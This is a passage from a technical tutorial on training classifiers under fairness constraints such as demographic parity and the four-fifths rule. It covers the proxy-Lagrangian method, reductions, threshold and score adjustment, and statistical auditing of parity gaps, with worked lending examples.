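Khatti's group conclude that constraints reduce accuracy less than penalties and need much less tuning. But their comparison also changes the fairness measure, because the penalty was on the squared parity gap and the constraint was on the ratio. The tuning argument is stronger. A run of 500 passes through the data on a laptop took about 11 minutes on Law School with any surrogate. On Adult it averaged 149 minutes with the covariance surrogate, 217 with the sigmoid and 380 with the smoothed step. Sixteen runs with the smoothed step took 101 hours in total, so finding a suitable weight by trial and error is slow even for a small network. These averages pool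 penalty and constraint runs, so they can't confirm the paper's statement that a single constrained run takes only slightly longer.

### Exact equality

Strict demographic parity requires exactly equal rates across groups. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* trains with one constraint per group that sets the group's rate equal to the overall rate. The only change to the multiplier rule is that $\lambda$ may go below zero, because training may have to raise or lower a group's rate.

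Requiring the squared difference to be at most zero allows the same set of models as requiring the difference to equal zero. However, the gradient of the squared difference is zero wherever the constraint holds, so no finite multiplier can keep the model at equality if the loss pulls it away. The alternative is to use two inequalities that keep the difference between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and the developer has to choose the tolerance $\varepsilon$.

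The paper compares exact equality with a tolerance on the COMPAS data, replacing each indicator with a sigmoid and repeating the test over ten random splits into training and test sets. Exact equality gave the smallest difference between group rates. A tolerance of 0.0001 gave nearly the same result and multipliers, while 0.01 left visibly larger differences. The paper therefore argues against using a tolerance. The benefit of exact equality is less clear for a lender, because it holds only for the relaxed rates on the training sample. In a group of 500 people, sampling error alone moves a rate of one half by about 0.02, which is more than either tolerance. Rules such as the four-fifths rule also set their own tolerance.

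Equality constraints can also prescribe the rates themselves. The paper trained models to approve a chosen share of every group. With a share of 0.5, test accuracy and group differences were about the same as under ordinary parity. Shares of 0.1 and 0.9 produced nearly constant classifiers. A bank with a fixed lending budget could use such a constraint to set its overall lending volume and equalise approval rates across groups in one training run.

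### Letting the hard metric set the multiplier

All the methods so far relax the constraint completely, so training stops pushing the gap down once the *relaxed* gap meets the limit. But only the model's update needs the relaxation, because it uses the constraint's slope. The update to the multiplier $\lambda$ uses only the constraint's value, which we can compute from the hard metric. Cotter and colleagues therefore use the surrogate to update the model and the hard metric to update $\lambda$, a scheme they call the *proxy-Lagrangian*.

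Suppose the lender in the first example, with eight applicants, wants a parity gap of at most 0.3 at a threshold of 0.5. To keep the arithmetic short, the model has one adjustable number, a shift added to the scores of everyone in group B, and the loss is 5 times the square of the shift. The surrogate is a sigmoid with $s=10$. In each round, the algorithm measures the hard gap, adds its excess over 0.3 to the multiplier, and then takes a gradient step of size 0.1 on the loss plus the multiplier times the relaxed gap.

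| Round | Shift | Relaxed gap | Hard gap | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.231 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.189 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.051 | 0.195 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.044 | 0.206 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.072 | 0.164 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

In round 1, the relaxed gap of 0.267 already meets the limit, so a fully relaxed constraint would leave the multiplier at zero and the model unchanged. But the hard gap exceeds the limit by 0.2, so the multiplier rises to 0.2. The relaxed gap falls by 1.305 per unit of shift, so the new shift is $0.1\times0.2\times1.305=0.026$, which is too small to change any decision. In round 2, the multiplier doubles to 0.4. The relaxed gap now pushes the shift up by $0.4\times1.39=0.56$ and the loss pushes it down by 0.26, both before scaling by the step size, so the shift grows by $0.1\times(0.56-0.26)=0.03$ to 0.056.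 This lifts the applicant at 0.45 over the threshold, and the hard gap drops to 0.25. The multiplier then declines until the loss pulls the applicant back below the threshold in round 5.

From round 5 the pattern repeats every five rounds, with one model whose gap is 0.5 followed by four whose gap is 0.25. The average is exactly 0.3. This is no accident. Each round adds at least $\eta_\lambda$ times the violation to the multiplier, so over $T$ rounds that start from a multiplier of zero,

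$$\text{average hard gap}\le\text{limit}+\frac{\text{final multiplier}}{\eta_\lambda T}.$$

After 100 rounds, the average here can exceed 0.3 by at most 0.005. The inequality holds for any surrogate. With a bad one, the multiplier would keep growing because the model's steps would never reduce the hard gap.

### Why the result is a mixture of models

The guarantee applies to an average over the models produced during training, and no single model in the example has a gap of 0.3. To use the average, a lender would pick one of those models at random for each applicant.

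Game theory explains why this is hard to avoid. One player chooses the model's parameters and the other chooses the multipliers. If the problem is convex, the game has an *equilibrium*, a pair of choices that neither player can improve alone, and this corresponds to a single best model that meets the limits. Non-convex problems may have no such pair. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) gives an example in which the best parameters for any multipliers are at a corner of the permitted region, and every corner breaks a limit. Similarly, no multiplier makes the middle model the best choice among the three with gaps of 0.20, 0.10 and 0. But an even mixture of the other two has an average gap of 0.10 and an average loss of 0.34, less than the middle model's 0.36.

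The full proxy-Lagrangian uses a more careful multiplier rule than the one in the table. The weights on the loss and the constraints add up to 1, so putting more weight on a violated constraint leaves less for the loss. The final mixture gives less probability to models from rounds when the loss had little weight. The rule also has to keep *swap regret* low, which means that no policy such as "whenever the weight was on constraint 1, put it on constraint 2 instead" would have done noticeably better in hindsight.

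The resulting mixture nearly meets the hard limits on average, and its average loss is nearly as low as that of the best model that meets the *relaxed* limits. The constraint violation and the excess loss both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The proof requires a surrogate constraint that is never below the hard one, which a hinge can provide but the sigmoid above does not. It also requires either a convex loss and convex surrogates or a subroutine that can solve non-convex problems almost perfectly. Training a neural network by ordinary gradient descent meets neither of these last two conditions, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

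The 2018 paper tests the method on the Adult dataset with linear models and hinge surrogates. In each of four groups, the share of high earners that the model identifies must be at least 95% of the overall share. The table shows test results for the two groups that missed this target without constraints.

| Multipliers respond to | Models in mixture | Error | Women | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
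| No constraints | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Surrogate | 100 | 16.3% | 114% | 126% |
| Surrogate, reduced | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Hard metric | 100 | 14.4% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Hard metric, reduced | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

When the hinge also controlled the multipliers, training made the model fairer than the limit required and lost about two points of accuracy. With the hard metric controlling them, training hit the target with almost no loss of accuracy. The shares are just under 95% because the reduced mixture met the limits exactly on the training data. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023) prove in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* that, in large samples, a limit met with no margin on the training data holds in the population only about half the time, so a developer needs a safety margin.

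### Getting down to one model

The reduced mixtures come from a step that Cotter and colleagues call shrinking. After training, the developer records the loss and the hard violation of each saved model and solves a linear program for the probabilities $p_t$ that minimise the average loss while keeping every average violation at or below the allowed level. With $m$ constraints, a mixture of at most $m+1$ models is enough. For the six models in the trace, the solution would use the round-1 model 20% of the time and the round-4 model 80% of the time, giving an average gap of 0.3 and an average loss of 0.011, slightly below the 0.013 of the round-4 model alone.

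Even a mixture of two models treats identical applicants differently, because it draws a model at random for each applicant. The group B applicant at 0.45 would get the loan four times out of five. Drawing one model and using it for everyone would avoid this, but would leave a 20% chance of a gap of 0.5.

A lender who wants a single model has several options, none with a guarantee. The simplest is to keep the last model, but in the example that model breaks the limit whenever training stops at the wrong point of the cycle. Cotter and colleagues also suggest averaging the few models in a reduced mixture, letting them vote, or choosing the best saved model. To choose the best one, they rank the models separately by loss and by worst violation, score each model by the worse of its two ranks, and select the model with the best score. In the trace, the round-4 model meets the limit with a gap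 of 0.25, at a small extra loss, and most lenders would surely choose it over a lottery.

### Ratios and other non-linear metrics

The proxy-Lagrangian handles limits on weighted sums of rates. The four-fifths rule fits this form after multiplying both sides by the ratio's denominator, but many metrics don't. Predictive parity, for example, divides by each group's number of positive predictions. That number depends on the model, so multiplying by the denominators leaves products of rates.

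Surrogates can also produce values that are invalid in a non-linear formula. In the second example of eight people, the hinge gave an average of 1.5 for group A. If this is used as an approval rate, the rejection rate is $-0.5$. Any metric that takes the logarithm of the rejection rate is then undefined, such as the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one distribution is from another.

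Narasimhan, Cotter and Gupta (2019), in *Optimizing Generalized Rate Metrics through Game Equilibrium*, add a third player. For each rate $R_k$ in the metric $\phi$, they introduce an ordinary number $\xi_k$ that acts as a target, and they rewrite the limit as

$$\phi(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_K)\le0,\qquad R_k(\theta)\le\xi_k\ \text{ for every } k.$$

This version applies to metrics that increase with every rate. Each round first sets the targets to their best values for the current multipliers, which needs no surrogate because $\phi$ is smooth in the targets. It then updates the model with a gradient step on the surrogate rates, weighted by the multipliers. Finally, it adjusts each multiplier according to how far the *hard* rate exceeds its target. The surrogate values never enter $\phi$, so they can safely exceed 1 or fall below 0.

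If $\phi$ and the surrogates are convex, the hard violation of the average mixture shrinks like $1/T^{\omega}$ and the excess loss like $1/T^{1/2-\omega}$. The developer picks $\omega$, which is between 0 and 1/2 and is not the penalty weight. At $\omega=1/4$, halving both errors takes 16 times as many rounds. The proof also covers the simple multiplier rule traced above for convex surrogates, which the earlier work had left as an open question.

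In one experiment, the objective was to bring each group's positive rate close to the overall share of positives in the data, as measured by KL divergence, with an error rate at most 1.1 times that of an unconstrained model. On Adult, the method that kept the hard metric in training reduced the divergence from 0.114 to 0.014, with the error exactly at the limit. A comparable method that used surrogates throughout reached only 0.071 and used only part of the permitted error. On a data set of crime rates in US communities, the divergence was 0.094 with the hard metric and 0.158 with surrogates throughout. On Law School, however, the fully relaxed method had a lower divergence, 0.040 against 0.054, and a smaller increase in error. Keeping the hard metric in training helps most when the surrogate is misleading, which is not the case on every data set. A single saved model performed about as well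 as the mixture on four of the six data sets.

For sums and differences of ratios, such as predictive parity, Narasimhan and colleagues offer two heuristics without convergence guarantees. One gives each numerator and denominator its own target. On COMPAS, they used this heuristic to limit the difference between two groups' *F-measures*, which combine the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives found. On test data, the difference still exceeded the limit, but the excess fell from 0.14 to 0.04.

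### Newer algorithms for neural networks

Researchers have since proposed many algorithms for constrained training with random samples. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2026) reviewed recent methods in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* and found none with a theoretical guarantee for the whole problem, which combines sampled constraints, inequality limits and a network that is neither convex nor smooth. They built a benchmark from US census data and implemented the three methods that come closest.

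The simplest method is the *stochastic switching subgradient* method, which has no multiplier. At each step, it estimates the constraint violation from a mini-batch. If the violation is within a tolerance, it takes a step to reduce the loss; otherwise, it takes a step to reduce the violation. This choice depends only on the constraint's value, so in principle it could be based on the hard metric, as the multiplier updates are in the proxy-Lagrangian.

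The second method, SSL-ALM, adds a squared violation term to the Lagrangian. It estimates the violation and the violation's gradient from separate samples to keep the gradient of the squared term unbiased. Its convergence theory covers only linear constraints, but Kliachkin and colleagues use it on non-linear ones for lack of an alternative. The third, *Stochastic Ghost*, solves a small quadratic problem at each step, much as SQP does. The solution from a single mini-batch is biased, so the method corrects the bias by combining solutions from four batches. One of these batches has a random size that is occasionally very large, and two of the others are its halves.

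The benchmark's constraints limit differences in the groups' average *loss*, because loss is continuous and approval rates are not. That makes the algorithms easier to compare but changes the fairness goal. Suppose everyone in group A repays and scores 0.9, and everyone in group B defaults and scores 0.1. The average logistic loss is 0.105 in both groups, so the constraint holds, but a threshold of 0.5 approves all of A and none of B. A developer who needs to limit differences in approval rates can still use these algorithms with a sharp surrogate for the rates, but has to measure the gap in actual approval rates separately.

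## Ways to avoid relaxing the metric

A developer needs a surrogate only if gradient descent has to lower a count. Some methods measure the hard metric without differentiating it, and others replace it with a criterion that already has a usable gradient.

### Turning the limit into training weights

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) replaces a fairness limit with a series of ordinary classification problems. For demographic parity, the limit keeps each group's positive rate within a chosen distance of the overall rate. As in the proxy-Lagrangian, the hard rates determine the multipliers. The multipliers change the penalty for approving members of each group, and a standard learning algorithm trains a new classifier with those penalties.

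In the first round, every mistake costs 1. Suppose the resulting classifier approves three of the four applicants in group A and one of the four in group B, as in the first example. The overall rate is 0.5, so A's rate is 0.25 too high and B's is 0.25 too low. For the next round, the algorithm adds these amounts to the cost of approving someone from each group:

$$\delta_A=\frac{\lambda_A}{p_A}-\lambda_A-\lambda_B,\qquad \delta_B=\frac{\lambda_B}{p_B}-\lambda_A-\lambda_B.$$

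Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the groups' shares of the data. The multiplier $\lambda$ is now positive for the group with the higher rate and negative for the other. If the groups are the same size, $\delta_B=-\delta_A$. If the limit is 0.05, the step size is 2, and the multipliers can add up to at most 1, then $\delta_A$ is 0.37.

| Applicant | Cost of rejecting | Cost of approving | Training label | Weight |
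|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 1 | 0.37 | approve | 0.63 |
| A, defaulted | 0 | 1.37 | reject | 1.37 |
| B, repaid | 1 | −0.37 | approve | 1.37 |
| B, defaulted | 0 | 0.63 | reject | 0.63 |

The label is the decision with the lower cost, and the weight is the difference between the two costs, so any algorithm that accepts weighted examples can train the next classifier. If $\delta_A$ rose above 1, even applicants from A who had repaid would get the label "reject".

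Suppose the eight scores are accurate repayment probabilities and the classifier may use group as an input. The expected loss is $p$ for rejecting someone with score $p$ and $1-p+\delta$ for approving them, so the best classifier approves scores above $(1+\delta)/2$. With thresholds of 0.69 for A and 0.31 for B, it approves two people from A and three from B. This overshoots by giving B the higher approval rate, but the algorithm's output is a mixture that picks one of its classifiers at random for each decision. An even mixture of this classifier and one that approves three people from A and one from B approves 62.5% of A and 50% of B, so each rate is 0.0625 from the overall rate, already close to the limit. If the classifier can't use group, the same weights favour applicants whose features are common in B.

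The reduction still involves some relaxation. Its guarantee assumes a learner that finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error, which is also a count. Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and boosted trees, which minimise smooth losses instead. With logistic regression and adjustments below 1, a single round is the same reweighting that Bendekgey and Sudderth derive from the log-sigmoid surrogate. But the reduction sets its weights from the hard rates, so it still detects violations when the surrogate is poor.

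The worst-case bound on the number of rounds is too high to be useful in practice. To guarantee an optimisation error of about 0.05 in the fairness limit and 0.02 in the error rate, the bound requires about 100 million rounds, each of which trains a classifier. The algorithm can stop much earlier because it measures its distance from the optimum in every round.

In tests on four data sets, the reduction generally matched or beat the other methods. But Agarwal and colleagues gave every method the protected attribute as an input, so the tests don't show how well the reduction works without it.

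Besides treating identical applicants differently, the mixture takes up a lot of storage, because the developer has to keep every intermediate model. According to *FIFA* (2022), a paper on fairness with imbalanced data, this makes it less feasible for large neural networks. With two groups, the developer can use a simpler method: try a range of values for $\delta_A$, train one classifier for each, and keep the one with the best trade-off. In the tests, this grid search did about as well on new data as the mixture. With four groups, it would have to cover three dimensions, which Agarwal's group consider too much computation.

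A developer also has to set the limit carefully. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of reference sheets on bias mitigation, notes that two groups on opposite sides of the overall rate can differ by up to twice the limit. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the reduction to decisions with more than two outcomes.

The reduction can't handle predictive parity because the metric's denominator, the number of applicants approved, changes with the classifier. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, handle it with a *meta-algorithm* that sets a lower and an upper bound on the share of approved applicants who repay in each group. If the lower bound is 72%, the number of approved applicants who repay must be at least 0.72 times the number approved. Both are counts of approvals, so the constraint is linear. An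 upper bound of 90% also gives a linear constraint, and the two bounds together keep the ratio between the groups' shares at 0.8 or more. The best bounds aren't known in advance, so the meta-algorithm solves the problem for a range of bounds. The analysis assumes the population's probabilities are known, but a developer has to estimate them.

### Adjusting scores or thresholds after training

A lender can also leave the model unchanged and give each group its own threshold. For the first eight applicants, a threshold of 0.5 for A and 0.35 for B approves three people from each group, so the gap on the sample is exactly zero without a gradient or surrogate. In Agarwal's tests, a method of this kind by Hardt and colleagues left gaps on new data that were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but its error rate was sometimes higher than the reduction's at a similar gap.

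Adjusting the scores instead can produce parity at every threshold. In *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a predictor for each group, then convert each score to a rank within the person's group. They convert that rank to a new score with a quantile function shared by all groups. For squared error and the standard logistic loss, the best shared function is the average of the groups' own quantile functions, weighted by group size. Other losses may have no such formula, so they estimate the function from data.

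For the eight applicants, this means averaging the scores of people with the same rank. The new scores are 0.85, 0.575, 0.5 and 0.25 in both groups, so every threshold approves the same share of each group. But at a threshold of 0.5, the applicant from B who scored 0.45 now gets the loan, and the applicant from A who scored 0.6 does not.

In both methods, the decision depends directly on the applicant's group. Franks and Miroshnikov write that US lending law prohibits this for characteristics such as race and gender, and that lenders often can't collect this information. Lee, Antonio and colleagues write in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) that insurers in the EU may not use gender as an input to prices.

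One remedy is to average the adjusted scores for the groups an applicant might belong to. If someone's adjusted score would be 0.5 as a member of A and 0.6 as a member of B, and their features suggest a 30% chance of belonging to B, their final score is 0.53. The lender then doesn't need to know the applicant's group, but parity is no longer exact. Franks and Miroshnikov used a version of this method, *optimal transport projection*, as a baseline, training a new tree ensemble to predict the adjusted scores from the ordinary features.

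### Searching without gradients

A developer who can compute a metric can lower it by trial and error, even if it has no gradient. In *predictor rescaling*, an earlier method by Miroshnikov and others, the developer shrinks or stretches each feature around a central value before passing it to the trained model. If a feature such as working hours contributes heavily to the gap, shrinking it makes applicants look more alike on that feature. The developer then measures the loss and the hard metric and tries another setting. They can pick settings at random (*random search*) or use the results so far to predict which setting is worth trying next (*Bayesian search*).

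Searching over parameter values doesn't require a gradient, so the model can be a tree ensemble and the metric can be the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. But the number of trials can grow quickly with the number of parameters. Trying every combination of three values per parameter takes 243 trials with five parameters and about $10^{19}$ with forty. Random and Bayesian search need far fewer trials, but they also get worse as parameters are added.

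### Giving a tree ensemble a gradient

Franks and Miroshnikov's own method keeps the relaxed metric and changes what gradient descent adjusts. It subtracts a learnable combination of fixed functions from the finished model's raw score $f_*(x)$:

$$f_\theta(x)=f_*(x)-\theta_0-\sum_{k}\theta_k\,w_k(x).$$

In the simplest version for a tree ensemble, $w_k(x)$ is the output of the $k$-th tree, so training multiplies that tree's contribution by $1-\theta_k$. The slope of the score with respect to $\theta_k$ is $-w_k(x)$, so if a tree adds 0.8 to an applicant's raw score, raising its $\theta_k$ by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.008. The tree's output still jumps when income crosses a cut-off, but training never moves the cut-offs.

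An ensemble may have 1,000 trees, and fitting a separate parameter for each could overfit. In *tree rebalancing*, Franks and Miroshnikov instead use 40 *principal components*, the combinations of trees that account for most of the variation in the trees' outputs. They also tested two versions with one parameter per feature. One subtracts a linear function of the features, and the other rescales each feature's *Shapley value*, a standard measure of its contribution to a score.

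The linear form also helps lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Many explanation methods are linear in the model, so the explanation of a corrected score combines the explanations of its parts with the same weights. A lender can compute the parts' explanations once and reuse them for every fairness level.

### Search against relaxed gradients

The first tests used two synthetic data sets with 20,000 records each, half for training and half for testing. Each had five features whose averages and spreads differed between two groups. The initial tree ensembles had Wasserstein-1 distances of 0.1746 and 0.1340 between the groups' scores. Predictor rescaling used 1,150 trials of random search and 1,050 steps of Bayesian search, which started from 100 random trials. The gradient methods used the relaxed squared gap over a grid of thresholds.

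Tree rebalancing and optimal transport projection gave the best trade-offs between fairness and accuracy on both data sets. Predictor rescaling did worse than these, but about as well as the two gradient methods with one parameter per feature. The comparison is informative because the true raw score was linear in the features, which makes the three families of models nearly the same. With five parameters, a search of more than 1,000 trials did about as well as gradients, whose advantage was that they could handle 40 parameters.

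Results on real data were mixed. On Adult, optimal transport projection and tree rebalancing again did best and predictor rescaling did worst, partly because its search adjusted only five of the twelve features. But when Franks and Miroshnikov let the search adjust every feature, its results visibly worsened on Adult and hardly changed on the bank data.

Tree rebalancing came last on the bank data, behind predictor rescaling. Only 2,261 of the 41,188 clients belonged to the protected age group, and Franks and Miroshnikov attribute the result to their 40 parameters overfitting noise in the recorded outcomes. They then replaced the prediction loss with a measure of how far the corrected scores moved from the original model's scores, which doesn't use the outcomes. With this change, tree rebalancing beat predictor rescaling and did nearly as well as optimal transport projection. On COMPAS, which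 has only five features and about 6,000 records, all the methods performed similarly.

Neural networks trained from scratch with the relaxed penalty did worse than the corrected tree ensembles on the Adult dataset, because the best network was much less accurate than the original ensemble. On the bank data, the networks beat all the gradient methods that adjust a finished model, as measured by AUC and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance.

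The experiments used the test data to choose the best models for every method, so all the results look somewhat better than they would on new data. Optimal transport projection also used the test data to decide when to stop training, which may explain part of its lead.

### Equal average predictions

Instead of changing the algorithm, a developer can change the criterion. The simplest differentiable one is equality of the groups' average predictions. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, measure departures from it with

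$$\text{DPVar}=\mathrm{Var}_A\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid A]\big),$$

where $A$ is now the protected attribute itself. DPVar is the variance of the average prediction as $A$ changes, so it is zero when people of every age or group get the same prediction on average.

For two groups, DPVar is the squared difference between their averages, multiplied by $p_Ap_B$, so it offers nothing beyond the linear surrogate. It becomes useful when the attribute is continuous, such as age, or has many dimensions. Only one person may then have a given value, so the developer can't simply average within groups. One existing method estimates the averages on a grid, but a grid with 18 values in each of ten dimensions would have 3.6 trillion points.

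Petrulionyte and colleagues instead train a second model, $h$, to predict the first model's output from the attribute alone. The gradient of DPVar is then

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h(A)-\mu)\,\nabla_\theta f(X)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average prediction. Gradient descent pushes predictions down for people whose attributes go with above-average predictions and up for the rest. The developer has to keep refitting $h$ as the main model changes, but doesn't need to differentiate through it.

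They compared this method, and a variant that does differentiate through the fitting of $h$, with four others on 21 data sets. At each of three limits on DPVar, the variant most often had the lowest prediction error. Both methods were also among the best on data about 1,994 US communities, where the attribute was a ten-dimensional description of each population. A penalty based on a kernel measure of dependence was among the best too, so the direct approach had no clear advantage there.

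Equal averages are the right goal when the prediction is what people receive, such as a wage or an insurance premium. They can also suit an employer who wants comparable average salary recommendations without forcing the whole distributions to match. Equal averages, like the linear surrogate, are a poor substitute for equal approval rates. Petrulionyte's group warn that DPVar does not control differences in spread or tails.

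### Layers that guarantee equal averages

A penalty on the difference in group averages doesn't guarantee that the final model will keep that difference within a set limit. Troxell and colleagues enforce the limit by adding a last layer to a neural network, which replaces a batch of predictions with the closest batch that meets it. For the first eight applicants, the average score is 0.625 in A and 0.4625 in B. To make the averages equal, the layer subtracts 0.08125 from every score in A and adds 0.08125 to every score in B. With a threshold of 0.5, the model then approves three people from A and two from B, so the hard gap is still 0.25.

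The layer has a usable gradient because it is piecewise linear. When the limit is binding, the layer removes the part of the gradient that would change the difference in averages and passes on the rest. The network can therefore learn predictions that are good after the correction, whereas a correction added after training only adjusts predictions learned without it. Replacing the averages with counts would bring back the step function.

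On 2,102 small-business loans, the developers compared the layer with the same correction applied after training. Both met the limits in all 25 random splits, and the layer's AUC averaged 1.46% higher. On two sets of face photographs, the layer was more accurate with all five types of network. With one of them, accuracy at detecting smiles was 91.8% against 88.8%. Networks trained with a heavy penalty on the averages did little better than guessing, but the developers had chosen the penalty to ensure the limits held.

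The layer has the same legal drawback as separate thresholds, since the correction depends on each applicant's group. An applicant's score also depends on who else is in the batch. With small batches, the limit may be impossible to apply sensibly, so Troxell's group let individual batches exceed it but raised a penalty as violations built up, which keeps the average gap per batch within the limit in the long run.

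*FairProp* (2026) builds a similar correction into the layers of neural networks that learn from links between people, applying it to the networks' internal representations. Its theoretical bound on the parity gap depends on both the difference between group averages and the spread within each group. Equalising the averages alone gave the smallest parity gap of the methods tested for classifying individuals, though it isn't guaranteed to reduce the gap.

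### Measures of dependence

Stricter criteria require the score to be statistically independent of the protected attribute, which rules out a gap at any threshold. Lee and colleagues use *distance covariance*, which is large when people who differ more in the attribute also tend to differ more in their scores, and zero only when score and attribute are independent. Kernel measures such as the *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) are also zero only under independence if the kernel is suitable, but a poorly chosen kernel can miss some kinds of dependence. In a controlled test by Petrulionyte's group, the HSIC penalty missed a nonlinear relation because it detected only linear association.

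For two groups, the square of distance covariance equals the energy distance multiplied by $2p_A^2p_B^2$. For the first eight applicants, this is $0.11875/8$, or about 0.015. The multiplier shrinks as the group sizes become more unequal. If one group makes up 4.8% of the data, as in one version of the bank data, the multiplier is about 30 times smaller than for equal groups, so the penalty needs a correspondingly larger weight.

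The measure is more useful with continuous attributes or several attributes at once. On COMPAS, Lee and colleagues first penalised only the difference between Caucasian and non-Caucasian defendants. That gap shrank, but gaps between men and women and among the other ethnic groups remained. Penalising dependence on all the attributes jointly brought the average predictions closer together across every combination of gender and ethnicity. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of people.

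Independence is the right goal when nobody knows the threshold or when the whole distribution matters. But a small remaining dependence, like a small Wasserstein-1 distance, can still allow a large gap at the threshold a lender eventually picks. Full independence also restricts differences that may not matter for the decision, which reduces accuracy somewhat. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) therefore requires parity only in the tails of the distribution, which would suit an employer concerned about who gets the highest salaries.

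## Checking the trained model against the hard metric

A small relaxed gap at the end of training means only that the surrogate's group averages are close on the training data. An auditor counts the model's actual decisions, usually about people who were not in the training data, so the developer should do the same count before an audit.

### The audit procedure

1. Set aside test data before training. Choose the penalty weight, sharpness, threshold and saved model on separate validation data, because a model picked for its small gap on some data usually looks fairer there than elsewhere.
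2. Compute the hard approval rates, their gap and their ratio on the test data, at the threshold the lender will use. Run the model with the lender's own software and number format, and treat a score exactly at the threshold as the live system does.
3. Repeat the count for every threshold the lender might plausibly adopt, and plot both groups' empirical CDFs on the same axes, so that the gap at each threshold is visible.
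4. Report the relaxed gap for the same people beside the hard one. For the first eight applicants at $s=10$, the two entries would be 0.267 and 0.5, which shows that the surrogate is too soft.
5. Compare the model's accuracy with that of a constant prediction, which gives everyone the more common outcome.
6. Put a confidence interval on every gap.
7. Retrain with several random seeds and report each result.

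When a rule sets a limit, a single number for the violation is useful. For the four-fifths rule, Khatti and colleagues use the larger of their two constraint values, which for the hard rates are $0.8\,P_A-P_B$ and $0.8\,P_B-P_A$. The model violates the rule if this number is above zero, and for the eight applicants it is $0.8\times0.75-0.25=0.35$.

A model can have a small gap and high accuracy yet be barely more accurate than a constant prediction. On the bank data, the tuned sigmoid of Yao and colleagues left a gap of only 0.014 with an accuracy of 88.9%, against 91.0% without a penalty. But only about 11.3% of the clients subscribed to the product, so a model that predicted "no" for everyone would be 88.7% accurate and have no gap at all. The penalty therefore reduced the model's accuracy advantage over a constant prediction from about 2.3 percentage points to about 0.2.

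### Sampling error at one threshold

Suppose a lender tests a model on 200 people from group A and 100 from group B, with these invented results.

| Threshold | A approved | B approved | Gap | 95% interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 140 | 55 | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.27 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 104 | 47 | 0.05 | −0.07 to 0.17 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 29 | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 | 0.97 |

The intervals extend about two standard errors on each side of the signed gap, where the standard error is

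$$\sqrt{\frac{P_A(1-P_A)}{m_A}+\frac{P_B(1-P_B)}{m_B}}.$$

With rates near 0.5, the standard error of the gap is about 0.06, so the measured gap of 0.05 does not show that the true rates differ. If the true rates were identical, the absolute gap in samples of this size would still average 0.05. A measured gap of zero would not rule out a true gap of 0.1 either, because its interval would run from −0.12 to 0.12. The measured ratio of 0.90 is just as uncertain. Its interval runs from about 0.71, which clearly fails the four-fifths rule, to 1.16, which would mean the model favours B.

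Yao and colleagues prove that the variance of the measured gap is at most $\tfrac14(1/m_A+1/m_B)$, whatever the rates. For 200 and 100 people, this again gives a standard error of 0.061. The smaller group contributes the larger term, so testing a million people from A instead of 200 would only reduce the error to 0.05. The lender needs about 770 people from each group to tell a gap of 0.05 from zero, and about 19,200 from each to measure a gap to within 0.01. Equal opportunity requires even more test data, because it counts only people with a good outcome.

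The same paper states a limit that the error in the measured gap should respect 95% of the time. For these 300 people the limit is about 0.08, which is too small. With a standard error of 0.06, the measured gap misses by more than 0.08 about one time in five. The proof treats the gap as a single average over all 300 people, and using each group's own size raises the limit to 0.17. (Both figures are direct calculations from the formulas.)

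Their practical conclusion still holds. A sample gap near zero does not guarantee a population gap near zero, so reducing the sample gap further isn't always an improvement. They compare reducing it too far to overfitting the prediction loss. If the training data contained only 200 people from one group and 100 from the other, a developer who gave up accuracy to reduce the gap from 0.03 to zero would mostly be fitting noise.

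A developer can also get an interval by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing people from the test data with replacement, recomputing the gap, and repeating this many times. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), which focuses on very small subgroups, reports that the fairness toolkit Fairlearn supports bootstrapping. The method can fail badly for such subgroups. If a model rejects all five members of a subgroup, every resample of that subgroup contains only rejections, so the interval for its approval rate has zero width, even though a true approval rate of 45% would produce five rejections about one time in 20.

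Some researchers treat the audit as a hypothesis test, which assumes that the model is fair and looks for evidence against it. In *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness*, Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues (2020) note that Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, could test equal opportunity at one threshold if adjusted for the random group sizes. Their own test handles several fairness conditions jointly. It uses predicted probabilities instead of decisions because the jump at the threshold makes the statistics difficult. A model can therefore pass the test and still have a large hard gap.

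A model can also easily pass any test of this kind when there is little data. With groups of 200 and 100 people, the test would miss a true gap of 0.1 more than 60% of the time. Comparing the interval with the limit is safer. The model passes if the whole interval is inside the limit and fails if the whole interval is outside. If the interval straddles the limit, the data can't show whether the model meets it, and collecting more is usually the sensible first choice. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) criticizes most audits for reporting their uncertainty without a rule for whether to mitigate, monitor, collect more data or do nothing.

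### Sampling error at every threshold

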